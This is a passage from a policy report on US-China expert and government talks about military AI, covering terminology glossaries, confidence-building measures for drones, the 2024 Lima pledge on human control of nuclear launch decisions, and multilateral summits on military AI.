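There were good reasons not to write joint definitions. The experts could not change official definitions, so a joint one would have been neither government's policy, and an officer in a crisis would still have used the term as his own forces do. A compromise would also have had to be vague enough for both sides to accept, hiding the differences that the exercise was meant to find. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, says the point was also to understand why the definitions differ.

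The Chinese team took encouragement from a glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022, after what Xiao describes as ten years of difficult discussion. Unlike the experts, those governments could commit themselves to the wording.

The Chinese and American entries on "meaningful human control" differ. The Chinese experts note that this is not an official military term and take it to mean that a person confirms the critical steps, such as verifying the target and carrying out the strike. The Americans require that operators make an informed decision, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have a well-tested weapon that they are trained to control. An operator who presses "confirm" at every step without knowing what he is attacking might satisfy the Chinese wording but not the American. The American wording might also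 let an operator knowingly launch a weapon that then finds its target alone, which might not meet the Chinese wording because nobody confirms the target.

The teams have since added terms for AI risks. At the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 such terms and each side defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans define a catastrophic risk partly by numbers, such as permanent harm to at least 20 per cent of a nation's population. This would be far too high a threshold for warning another government, because it would exclude almost every incident that a hotline could help with.

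### "Autonomous weapons system" in both versions

The American glossary takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from a Pentagon directive. A weapon is autonomous when, once a person has activated it, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

The Chinese glossary draws on a paper that China submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. China proposed to divide these weapons into an "unacceptable" class, which states would ban, and an "acceptable" class, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics:

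- It carries enough force to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it after activation.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions beyond what people can predict.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control and a person can intervene at any time. The two approaches sort the same machines differently:

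| Machine | American definition | Chinese approach |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that flies itself and only takes photographs | Not an autonomous weapon | Autonomous, but of no humanitarian concern |
| A drone that finds and attacks radars by itself while an operator can stop it | Autonomous weapon | Acceptable, subject to regulation |
| A machine with all five characteristics | Autonomous weapon | Unacceptable, subject to a ban |
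| The same machine with a working off switch | Autonomous weapon | Outside the ban, if a weapon must have all five characteristics |

Suppose China offers to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons", and a newspaper or a hurried official shortens this to "autonomous weapons". Americans may conclude that China is willing to give up drones that choose their own targets. But China would be giving up only a weapon that no commander is likely to want, because nobody could stop it and it would attack regardless of target. When Americans later saw Chinese drones hunting for radars, they would suspect China of cheating.

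The difference could do more damage in a crisis. Suppose a Chinese drone fires on an American patrol boat under the supervision of an operator who did not choose the target. An American officer calls to ask whether the drone was acting autonomously. His Chinese counterpart takes "autonomously" to mean outside all human control, so he truthfully answers no. The American concludes that a person selected the boat and ordered the attack, and mistakes an accident for an act of war. The officers would do better to ask who chose the target and whether anyone could have stopped the drone.

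The words are also hard to interpret outside negotiations. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found it difficult to judge the sophistication of Chinese weapons described or advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized". A foreign analyst reading such an advertisement may not know whether the weapon chooses its own targets or only steers itself.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, encountered the same problem in the other series of talks. He says the two sides were "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until both published their definitions.

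### A list of measures for military AI

In January 2021 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, published *AI and International Stability* (2021) by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology. It contained the first detailed list of confidence-building measures for military AI. Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, had argued for such measures in February 2020, with the Incidents at Sea Agreement as his model, and Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) had done so that September in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*.

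Horowitz and Scharre offer the 13 measures on the CNAS list as ideas for further study. Four are general, including expert dialogues, talks between armed forces and a code of conduct. Another four concern safety and testing. Governments could publicly stress the importance of testing, describe how they test military AI, agree on common standards, and share civilian research on safety. All four of these could also improve a rival's weapons, and Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a reliable enemy system is more dangerous than an unreliable one.

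Two measures concern nuclear weapons. Under one, nuclear powers would keep humans in control of launch decisions, a principle that Biden and Xi affirmed almost four years later. The other would ban nuclear weapons from unmanned submarines, bombers and similar craft that return to base. Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed nuclear weapons on such craft, and thought states would find it easier to renounce something they did not yet have. Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, so the ban would have required it to give up more than other countries.

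### An incidents agreement for drones

The other three measures deal with encounters between autonomous systems in places such as the South China Sea. Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement modelled on the naval one of 1972, which could be less formal and need not be legally binding. They do not draft its text, but suggest what it and the measures around it could include:

- Common rules of behaviour for autonomous craft that meet, especially at sea and in the air.
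- A "shoot-second" rule, under which an autonomous craft fires only if someone has fired on it.
- Advance information about plans to send autonomous systems into disputed areas.
- Consultation between the armed forces, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress.
- Paint, lights, flags or radio signals that show how autonomous a craft is.
- Areas that autonomous craft do not enter, such as demilitarised zones and airliner routes.

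The best rules for this purpose are ones that a state would harm itself by breaking. An army that kills prisoners gives its enemies a reason not to surrender. A rule against shooting first could work the same way. If every country announces that its drones will return fire but never fire first, nobody gains by shooting first unless they want a fight. A government could even adopt the rule alone and hope that others follow, as a driver might announce that he will keep to the right.

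The agreement also works without access to a rival's code, because a navy can watch how a drone behaves, just as it could watch a Soviet destroyer. If a drone cuts through a formation or fires first, the other side knows that the drone broke the rules, but not whether its owner intended it to.

Markings are less dependable because they are easy to fake. A fighter pilot can tip his wing to show that he is carrying missiles, but nobody can verify a drone's software by looking at its paint. A drone may also switch between modes during a mission, and even operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing. Forbidden areas are politically difficult because the places where an accident would be most dangerous are often claimed by two countries, and a government that kept its drones out might appear to be weakening its claim.

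### What a drone can do that a captain cannot

Much of the case for the agreement rests on comparing drones with the ship's officers for whom navies wrote the earlier rules. A drone follows its instructions exactly and in the same way every time, and it does not fire out of fear or anger. A captain who thinks a missile is coming may have only seconds to decide, and he risks his crew's lives if he obeys a rule against firing first. An unmanned boat has no crew, and its owner can accept losing it. A drone may therefore keep the shoot-second rule better than a captain would.

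But a drone can only obey the rule if it can detect when someone has fired on it. Its sensors might mistake a flare or a collision for an attack. It would then return fire, and the other side's drone would do the same, even though both were programmed to follow the rule. Even simple programs can escalate by reacting to each other, as in 2011, when automated pricing on Amazon pushed a book about flies to more than $23 million. Booksellers have time to correct a price, but two drones may have exchanged several shots before anyone on shore notices.

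A captain can also understand an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", an example from Horowitz and Scharre. He can see that a fishing boat has lost its steering, or ignore an instruction that no longer makes sense. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a warning of an American nuclear attack was a false alarm. A drone does what its programmers told it to do, and they cannot foresee every situation.

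Commanders may also be unable to recall a drone that has lost its radio link. Human troops can be out of reach too, as when British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans because news that their governments had signed a peace treaty had not yet arrived. But one reason for making drones autonomous is to let them carry on without a link, so armed forces will sometimes choose to lose contact.

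Rivals also treat drones differently from crewed craft. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and in 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Both countries would probably have hesitated longer if people had been on board. The shoot-second rule does not settle what a drone should do when someone tries to capture, ram or jam it. An agreement would most need to cover these cases, because they are more likely in peacetime than a missile attack.

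Yearly reviews between the two navies did much to make the 1972 agreement work. After an incident, a captain can explain his actions to his admiral, who can then answer for him at these reviews. For a drone, the navy would have to bring recordings, which might reveal what its sensors can detect.

States might also abandon the rules in wartime, as they did with submarines. For centuries, rules on capturing ships at sea had required attackers to provide for the crews' safety. A submarine had to surface to do this, which made it easy to sink, and in the First World War states stopped trying. Shooting second carries little risk on patrol, but a navy that does so in battle could lose if a swarm's first strike decides the outcome. An agreement of this kind therefore has the best prospects in peacetime. Even in peacetime, American and Chinese ships and aircraft still have dangerous encounters, despite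 a further understanding the two countries reached in 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air.

### Objections to expert talks

None of the people who wrote these glossaries and lists could put them into effect. Horowitz and Scharre accept that this limits what expert talks can achieve, but point out that it also means a government risks little by letting them happen.

R. David Edelman, of the American team, gave a fuller defence in July 2026, stressing time as well as deniability. He told Brookings that officials do not have time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies" on every question, so they rely on outsiders who do. He argues that experts should bring better ideas, but does not claim that they have better access than diplomats. This is persuasive for work such as the glossary, which needed long, patient comparison, but more study does not help when officials already understand a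 proposal and do not want it.

Another complaint is that the Chinese participants are closer to their state than the Americans are to theirs. The list of 14 people who worked on the Chinese glossary supports this. Two worked at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, and two more were retired senior colonels who had taught or done research at the National Defense University. The former official in the other series assumes that someone at every meeting is assigned to collect information on the Americans. He does not mind, because he wants his views to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get them there quickly.

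The American participants also have ties to their government. Kahl had run policy at the Pentagon, and the American team in the other series met Pentagon officials before its 2024 session in Thailand and planned to report back afterwards. Such ties help experts pass on ideas but make it harder to judge what the other side really thinks, because a Chinese expert who repeats official policy may believe it or may have no choice. The Chinese participants sometimes disagree in public. At the 2025 discussion Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar, doubted that current methods would lead to AI that matches people at most mental tasks, while Xiao said that Chinese scientists were fiercely divided on the question. But this was a fairly safe subject. On military AI, Schneider observed that the United States had published its policies and that the Americans were still waiting for similar statements from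 China.

Some critics think the talks include too few engineers. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, write that most participants in recent track two talks on AI have been foreign policy and military professionals. Their criticism carries weight because Sun Chenghao belongs to the Tsinghua team. Of the 14 people on the glossary list, only one worked in a technical department. Xu and Sun would add scientists and people from companies, who know how AI systems behave in use and could move the talks from politics to practical problems. Lu makes a related point from his experience with cyberspace, where governments spent years on norms of good behaviour that nobody could verify and ended up accusing each other of breaking them. He thinks AI safety is a better subject because it is more technical and neither side wants to lose control of its systems.

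Engineers would be most useful for questions such as how to test a weapon or whether a marking can show its level of autonomy. They would be less help in judging how a navy will react when a drone fires on its ship, which is a question for officers and diplomats. The early talks needed both groups but had far more officers and diplomats than engineers.

The most serious objection to expert talks is that they may replace action. Between 2019 and 2022 there was little for them to replace, because the two governments had no official dialogue on AI. Xiao thinks experts should prepare while governments are not ready, and by that standard the early rounds succeeded. But once governments begin to talk, they can cite expert meetings as progress while changing nothing. Xiao concedes that political tension limited what the teams achieved, and that each new round of sanctions made it harder to meet.

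One participant told DefenseScoop that without track two talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023, because officials first had to become comfortable with the subject. He spoke anonymously and had an interest in the claim, and nobody can check it without the governments' papers. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks have at least produced material others can use, including the glossaries and, later, the lists of measures that Sisson and her Chinese counterparts published.

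Ryan Hass, who directs the China Center at Brookings, says that progress in the dialogue has been "very jagged". Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then the talks suddenly become much more productive. This fits the long gap between the first meeting in 2019 and the glossaries of 2024. Such uneven progress also makes failure hard to recognise, because a stalled dialogue looks the same as one that is about to make progress. Funders and governments could reduce this problem by asking the teams to say in advance what they hope to finish, such as a set of definitions or a draft incidents agreement, and by when.

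## Official talks and the pledge on nuclear weapons, 2023 and 2024

Biden and Xi made AI a subject for official talks on 15 November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between their governments. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a short report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says only that they agreed to establish talks on AI. Because the Chinese version gave no purpose for the talks, it left room for anything connected with AI, including the American export controls that keep advanced chips out of China.

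When Biden spoke to reporters after meeting Xi, he mentioned AI third, after the drug trade and the return of direct contact between the two countries' armed forces. He said the United States and China would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). The two countries had not yet made any commitments on AI that could be verified.

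Before the summit there were rumours of a firmer agreement on AI. None came, and by late April 2024 the two sides had made little progress in defining their working group, according to CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024). CNAS warned that the talks might go wrong because China would want to complain about export controls and the United States would want to discuss how AI enables human rights abuses in China. Since a working group could settle neither issue, CNAS advised the two sides to get through both quickly and move on to subjects such as standards for testing civilian AI.

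### One meeting in Geneva

The Woodside agreement led to only one meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A few days earlier, US officials said the talks were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They expected an exchange of views on technical risks and no joint statement, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024).

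The Chinese foreign ministry announced a broader agenda that covered the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item allowed each side to raise its complaints. According to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024), a US official said before the talks that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The official said the talks would let Washington raise this directly.

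The governments published separate summaries. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Americans said they had compared approaches to AI safety and raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese side called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and protested against American "restrictions and repression", in the English wording of CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Both summaries also mentioned the benefits of AI for development. Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese foreign ministry's longer summary, saw "very limited consensus" and no material result.

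MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates. They say the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The published lists of delegates only partly support this. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office also took part. But the Chinese ministries for science and industry and the internet regulator sent people too. The leaders of the American delegation, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, were policy officials responsible for technology. The lists do not show how many people on either side could have discussed how to test a model.

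The mismatch was more in the leaders' areas of work. Chhabra and Center worked on technology, while Yang worked on relations with America, in which chip controls were one of the main disputes. The US team also included the Commerce Department, which housed the new American AI safety institute but also ran the export controls. A Chinese official who met that department could be expected to raise the controls.

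Ryan Hass of Brookings blamed the failure on poor preparation. In Brookings' discussion of July 2026, he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". The two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Hass gave no details of the preparation, but his explanation fits the record well, because the two published agendas already differed the day before the meeting. Better-matched delegations would still have had to agree on what to discuss.

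The failure of Geneva was that the two sides did not meet again, not that they reached no agreement, since Washington had promised no result. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, in an essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says the meeting made AI a "standing item" in official dialogue. That description is too generous for a single meeting. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned soon after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. The two governments did not agree to start a new dialogue until May 2026.

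Later accounts also disagree about the subject of the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it focused on military uses of AI. Neither government's summary mentions military AI or nuclear weapons, and neither list of delegates includes a defence ministry. When a reporter asked beforehand whether nuclear weapons would be a priority, a US official said only that he or she expected to discuss "the full range of risks". The delegates may have discussed military AI in private, but nothing in the official record shows that it was the focus. If it had been, the nuclear pledge that followed six months later would look like a natural result of the Geneva meeting, but on the public evidence the pledge originated elsewhere.

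### The sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words in the English text of *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Both governments added, more vaguely, that the two countries should develop other military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way.

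Chinese state media were less consistent. In their Chinese-language report for Xinhua, Han and Yang kept the nuclear sentence but left out the one on other military AI and the need to address AI risks and make AI safer. Their wording can also mean that the two countries should keep to a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons, which would cover the whole of their use and not only the decision to use them. The ministry's English text supports the narrower meaning. Xinhua's short English item *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) refers to human control "instead of AI".

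The words "instead of AI" are helpful because the sentence that both governments published does not mention AI. The surrounding sentences connect it to AI. Taken literally, the published sentence would also rule out an automatic launch system that contained no AI.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reported that it was also the first time China had made it at all. Sullivan called it an agreement, although in the published texts the leaders only "affirmed" a need. Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the statement "a big victory" for Biden.

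Sullivan's own claims were more modest. He did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried more about the long-term risk if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in these fields, and he presented the sentence as a place to start. He hoped it would lead to more work on reducing nuclear risk, meaning ways to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, not limits on the number of weapons. But he predicted no further steps, and he answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether Trump had given any assurance that he would carry out the agreement.

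The two governments did not say in Lima how they would continue the talks, and neither account mentions a second meeting on AI. According to Han and Yang, Xi said that the two countries had restored or created more than 20 channels of communication in four years, and he listed fields from defence to farming, but not AI.

### Six steps from warning to launch

The pledge covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which comes in the middle of a longer process. The details differ between countries and many are secret, but any government responding to a suspected attack has to go through roughly the same steps.

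| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Do the words of the pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars detect what may be missiles | Tell launches from other sources of heat | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading | Combine sensor data and intelligence into one estimate | No |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader and present options | Draft and rank the options, and predict the rival's response | No |
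| Decision | The leader orders the use of nuclear weapons or declines to | Choose in the leader's place | Yes |
| Transmission | Staff encode the order and send it to the crews | Find a route for the order when links are damaged | Only if AI creates or changes the order |
| Release | Crews check that the order is genuine and launch | Check the order and launch without a crew | Probably not, if a person gave the order |

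Armed forces have the strongest reasons to use AI in the early steps. A missile fired from one continent at another takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes less. Detecting the launch, checking it and reaching the leader use up much of that time. Software that did these steps faster would give the leader longer to think, which is one reason neither government is likely to give up using AI for them.

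How the pledge applies after a leader has decided to use nuclear weapons is less clear. Software that carries a genuine order to a submarine leaves the human decision intact, while software that sent an order nobody had given would plainly break the pledge. The pledge does not mention the decision to stop, so it does not address a system that fails to deliver a leader's cancellation. It also does not require a human crew at the point of launch. Crews today can question an order that makes no sense, but a government could replace them with software without breaking the pledge, as long as a person at the top still gave every order.

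The United States had already promised more on its own than it affirmed jointly with China. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, from warning of an attack to release of the weapons. The shorter joint statement was presumably easier for Beijing to accept, since it does not address how China's warning or communications systems work.

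The pledge also leaves open when the person has to decide. In peacetime, a leader might switch on a system that would launch nuclear weapons if it detected explosions in the capital and lost contact with the government. The government could argue that a human had made the decision months in advance. Most people would say the pledge should prevent this, but its wording does not settle whether it does. The pledge also does not cover nuclear weapons on unmanned craft, which Horowitz and Scharre had proposed to ban. A person could order a nuclear-armed underwater drone to attack and leave its software to find the target.

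### How AI could settle a human decision

Suppose two nuclear powers are in the third day of a naval crisis. At three in the morning, one country's satellite detects several bright flashes from a fuel depot fire in the area where the other keeps its missiles. An AI model that combines data from satellites, radars and spies was trained on simulated nuclear attacks, because nobody has ever recorded a real one. The rival's missile trucks had left their garages the day before because their commanders feared being hit first. The model treats this as preparation for an attack and estimates a 94 per cent probability that one has begun.

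Another program has drafted the possible responses and ranked them by how many of the country's own missiles would survive, so waiting comes last. An aide wakes the president, who sees a map, three options, the figure of 94 per cent and a clock showing eight minutes. He asks his senior general whether the attack is real. The general, whose staff rely on the same model, replies that it has never been wrong in an exercise, and the president orders a strike.

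A person made that decision, so his government kept to the wording of the pledge. He was free to refuse, but nothing he saw gave him a reason to. The software had selected the evidence, estimated the danger, set the deadline and ranked the choices. It had also shaped the opinion of the only adviser he asked.

Stanislav Petrov was in a better position in 1983 because he could see that his sources disagreed. The Soviet warning system reported only a handful of missiles, which seemed to him an odd way to start a nuclear war, and ground radars did not confirm them. In the scenario, the model has merged the sources into a single number, so no one can see that they disagree.

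If human control means a real chance to decide otherwise, the president needs more than the right to say no. He needs some evidence that has not passed through the model, such as a separate report from a radar operator. The display would have to show him where the sensors disagree and what he would gain by waiting. He also needs time, and a government can give him more without changing any software if it plans to respond only once it is certain of an attack. The words agreed in Lima do not imply any of these requirements.

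AI could also make a false alarm less likely. A better model might have recognised the fire, or detected that the flashes did not move like missiles. The danger in the scenario is relying on one system for every step before the decision. A ban on AI would not be the only way to avoid that, and officers could rely just as heavily on an older computer.

### Did the experts produce the pledge?

The Brookings-Tsinghua teams reached the same position before their governments announced it. After the teams met in Munich in February 2024, and some weeks before the Geneva talks, Brookings reported that they agreed that people, not AI, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. The pledge uses similar wording, but the experts' version is arguably better because it mentions AI and makes people responsible for the decision.

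At a public event in January 2025, Colin Kahl said his team was proud that the two presidents had endorsed this principle, but he did not say that the experts had caused it. At the same event, Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the dialogue, said the progress on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary", according to the Brookings transcript. This is hard to believe, because the six terms that the teams discussed in Munich, such as "unmanned systems" and "lethality", had no particular connection with nuclear launch decisions. The two sides' glossaries also define "meaningful human control" differently, so the presidents did not take an agreed definition from them.

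The experts cannot have produced the American policy, because the United States already had it. In early May 2024, less than two weeks before Geneva, the State Department official Paul Dean said the United States had made "a very clear and strong commitment" that only a human being would decide to use nuclear weapons. He added that it had done so publicly with Britain and France, according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon when it published the 2022 review, so the idea may well have come into the expert talks from the US government.

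MacCarthy and Schonander's view that only the timing and setting needed negotiation implies that Beijing had also decided on the policy for itself, but they cite no official from either side to support this. Some evidence suggests that Beijing was at least reluctant to say so in public. Dean had asked China and Russia to match the Western declarations, preferably together with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently declined to sign a text on the subject at a conference in Seoul, and asked whether its position had changed. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," Sullivan replied, and left the reporters "to fill in the gaps".

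Chinese officials may have changed their minds after hearing from their experts. The Tsinghua team had accepted the principle at least six months earlier, and its members were well placed to tell Beijing that China would lose nothing by agreeing. But the officials may have held the same view for years and waited for a moment that suited them. A joint statement with the American president offers more prestige than signing a text drafted by other countries. US officials had also been asking China directly, so the experts were not the only people to bring the idea to Beijing.

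The Chinese experts' early agreement does not settle the matter either. They may have been ahead of their government, or they may have known its position and felt safe repeating it. The wording and timing of their agreement fit both explanations. Determining which is right would require a briefing paper from the Tsinghua team or an account from a Chinese official who took part in the decision, and neither has appeared.

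The evidence supports a smaller claim. The expert talks showed before Geneva that a well-connected Chinese team could accept the principle in almost the same words the presidents later used. This probably made it less risky for American officials to propose the principle, since a president does not want to ask for a joint statement and be refused. The talks were useful, but the experts would have to share the credit with the diplomats who asked openly and with the two governments, which did not have to give up anything they wanted.

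### Sun Chenghao's proposals to extend the pledge

In 2026, Sun proposed ways for the two countries to build on the pledge. He describes the pledge as a principle that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", which is broader than what the presidents affirmed. His proposals would bring the pledge closer to that description.

Sun suggests that China and the United States could encourage other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the principle. Britain and France had already made the commitment alongside the United States, so Russia's agreement would be the main gain among the three. Sun does not mention India, Pakistan or North Korea, whose leaders might have even less time to check a warning because their likely enemies are so close. He also suggests that China and the United States could promote joint statements at the United Nations, where governments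 have since voted on AI in nuclear command.

He would also extend the principle to other strategic systems with a strong deterrent effect. He does not say which, and suggests that experts first discuss the definition in track two talks. Long-range conventional missiles are an obvious candidate, and cyber weapons that could shut down a country's power supply might be another. Agreement would be harder here than on nuclear weapons, because the governments would be giving up something of military value. A cyber defence may be too slow to work if a person has to approve each response. In November 2026 Trump and Xi took a broader approach, with their unpublished agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions.

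To deepen the pledge, Sun proposes that the two sides break nuclear weapon systems and possible conflicts down into steps, from deployment to decision, identify the specific risks of AI at each step, and then agree on red lines. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control "unrealistic" and wants the two sides to consider its possible benefits too. This is his most useful proposal because it covers steps that the present wording leaves out. He gives no examples of red lines, but one might be that no leader should receive a warning of attack that rests on a single AI system. Another might be that a person must confirm every launch order both where it is sent and where it is received.

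Sun expects little openness about nuclear forces in the near term because they are so secret, and he notes that verification and a lack of trust also make such talks harder. On military matters he would therefore promote and deepen the principles already agreed before starting detailed official talks or technical cooperation. This is hard to reconcile with his plan to go through nuclear systems step by step, because an honest account of where a country's warning system uses AI would also show a rival where to attack it. Experts could avoid some of the difficulty by working on an invented country's command system, much as the Brookings-Tsinghua teams do in their war games. They could then agree on red lines without describing their own forces, though each government would still have to take the other's word that it kept to them.

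## Multilateral agreements among governments and among scientists, 2023 to 2026

Sun wants to bring Britain, France and Russia into the Lima pledge, which would require larger groups of governments to agree on military AI. Governments began trying to do so in February 2023, when the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague.

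About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's "call to action". They affirmed that people remain responsible for decisions made with AI, and invited one another to write national strategies and principles for its military use. A government could carry out nearly all of the text by publishing a policy paper. The hosts had not invited Russia. Israel attended but did not endorse the text.

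### Ten measures without China

At the same summit the United States announced a text of its own, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It issued a revised version that November, and 58 states had endorsed it by late November 2024. China and Russia had not. The declaration contains ten measures, and these are the most concrete:

- Governments carry out legal reviews so that their military AI complies with the law of war.
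- Senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, such as weapons.
- Defence staff can audit the data, methods and design documents behind a system.
- Operators learn a system's limits, so that they do not trust its output too readily.
- Developers test each system for clearly defined uses, and keep testing it throughout its life.
- Armed forces can switch off a system that behaves in ways nobody intended.

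The measures closely follow existing Pentagon requirements, so the United States gave up nothing and its allies got a ready-made set of standards. The endorsing states met in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. But no government has to report to the others or admit inspectors. Outsiders can check whether an army has published rules on training, but they can't check whether a drone can still be switched off when an enemy jams its radio.

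The February version also repeated the Pentagon's 2022 promise to keep a person involved in every critical step in using nuclear weapons. The United States removed the promise from the November version, which probably made it easier for states that oppose nuclear weapons altogether to endorse the text.

The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that included the same promise. About 60 states endorsed the blueprint, including the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint. Two months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed only the narrower principle of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

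### Why both powers refused the A Coruña text

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 participating countries, 35 signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Reuters reported that the signatories committed to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where consistent with national security. That condition let each government decide how much to disclose.

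Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party, gives the fullest explanation of the two refusals. In Geopolitechs' summary, Jin argues that Washington feared rules would slow its deployment of military AI and erode its lead, and did not want to write them with China. He says China found "responsible use" too vague and thought the declaration would lock in the advantage of countries that had started earlier, when China was catching up quickly and wanted room to continue. Jin adds that both governments doubted anyone could verify the rules, so each feared the other would sign and cheat.

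His account of American motives comes from a rival of the United States, and it refers to "binding" rules although the declaration was not binding. American statements support part of it. Three months earlier, in its *Explanation of vote* on a UN resolution, the US delegation rejected any UN control over AI but welcomed talks on military AI "outside the UN". The REAIM summits are outside the UN, so that objection cannot explain the US refusal in A Coruña, and a wish to avoid constraints on its actions is a better explanation.

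China's official position fits Jin's account less well. Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry, who led the delegation, told the summit that weapons should always remain under human control and that countries should stop pursuing absolute military advantage. He also wanted the UN to have a role and rules to be based on broad consensus. China had argued much the same in The Hague in 2023 but still endorsed that summit's text. By 2026 it still preferred the UN, but the text was more specific and China's own military AI was more advanced. Endorsing the 2026 text would also have meant accepting principles that its main rival, the United States, had not accepted.

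### Bletchley and the meetings after it

Governments had meanwhile started a separate series of summits on civilian AI. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. The United States and China both signed, six months before their first official talks on AI. The signatories recognised that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to identify shared risks, study them together and meet again, and accepted that national policies might differ. The declaration does not deal with military AI, and its promises are so general that they would be hard to break.

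The next day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed to work together on testing models before and after release. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to define when a model's risks become severe, for example when it could help a non-state actor make chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the summit but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China and about 60 others signed a general text on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused.

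| Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China | Most specific content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | National strategies for military AI |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28, and the EU | Yes | Yes | Joint study of risks, further meetings |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No | Audits, testing and a way to switch systems off |
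| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | Human control at every critical nuclear step |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 | No | No | Chains of command, shared information on oversight |

### The UN votes on AI and nuclear command

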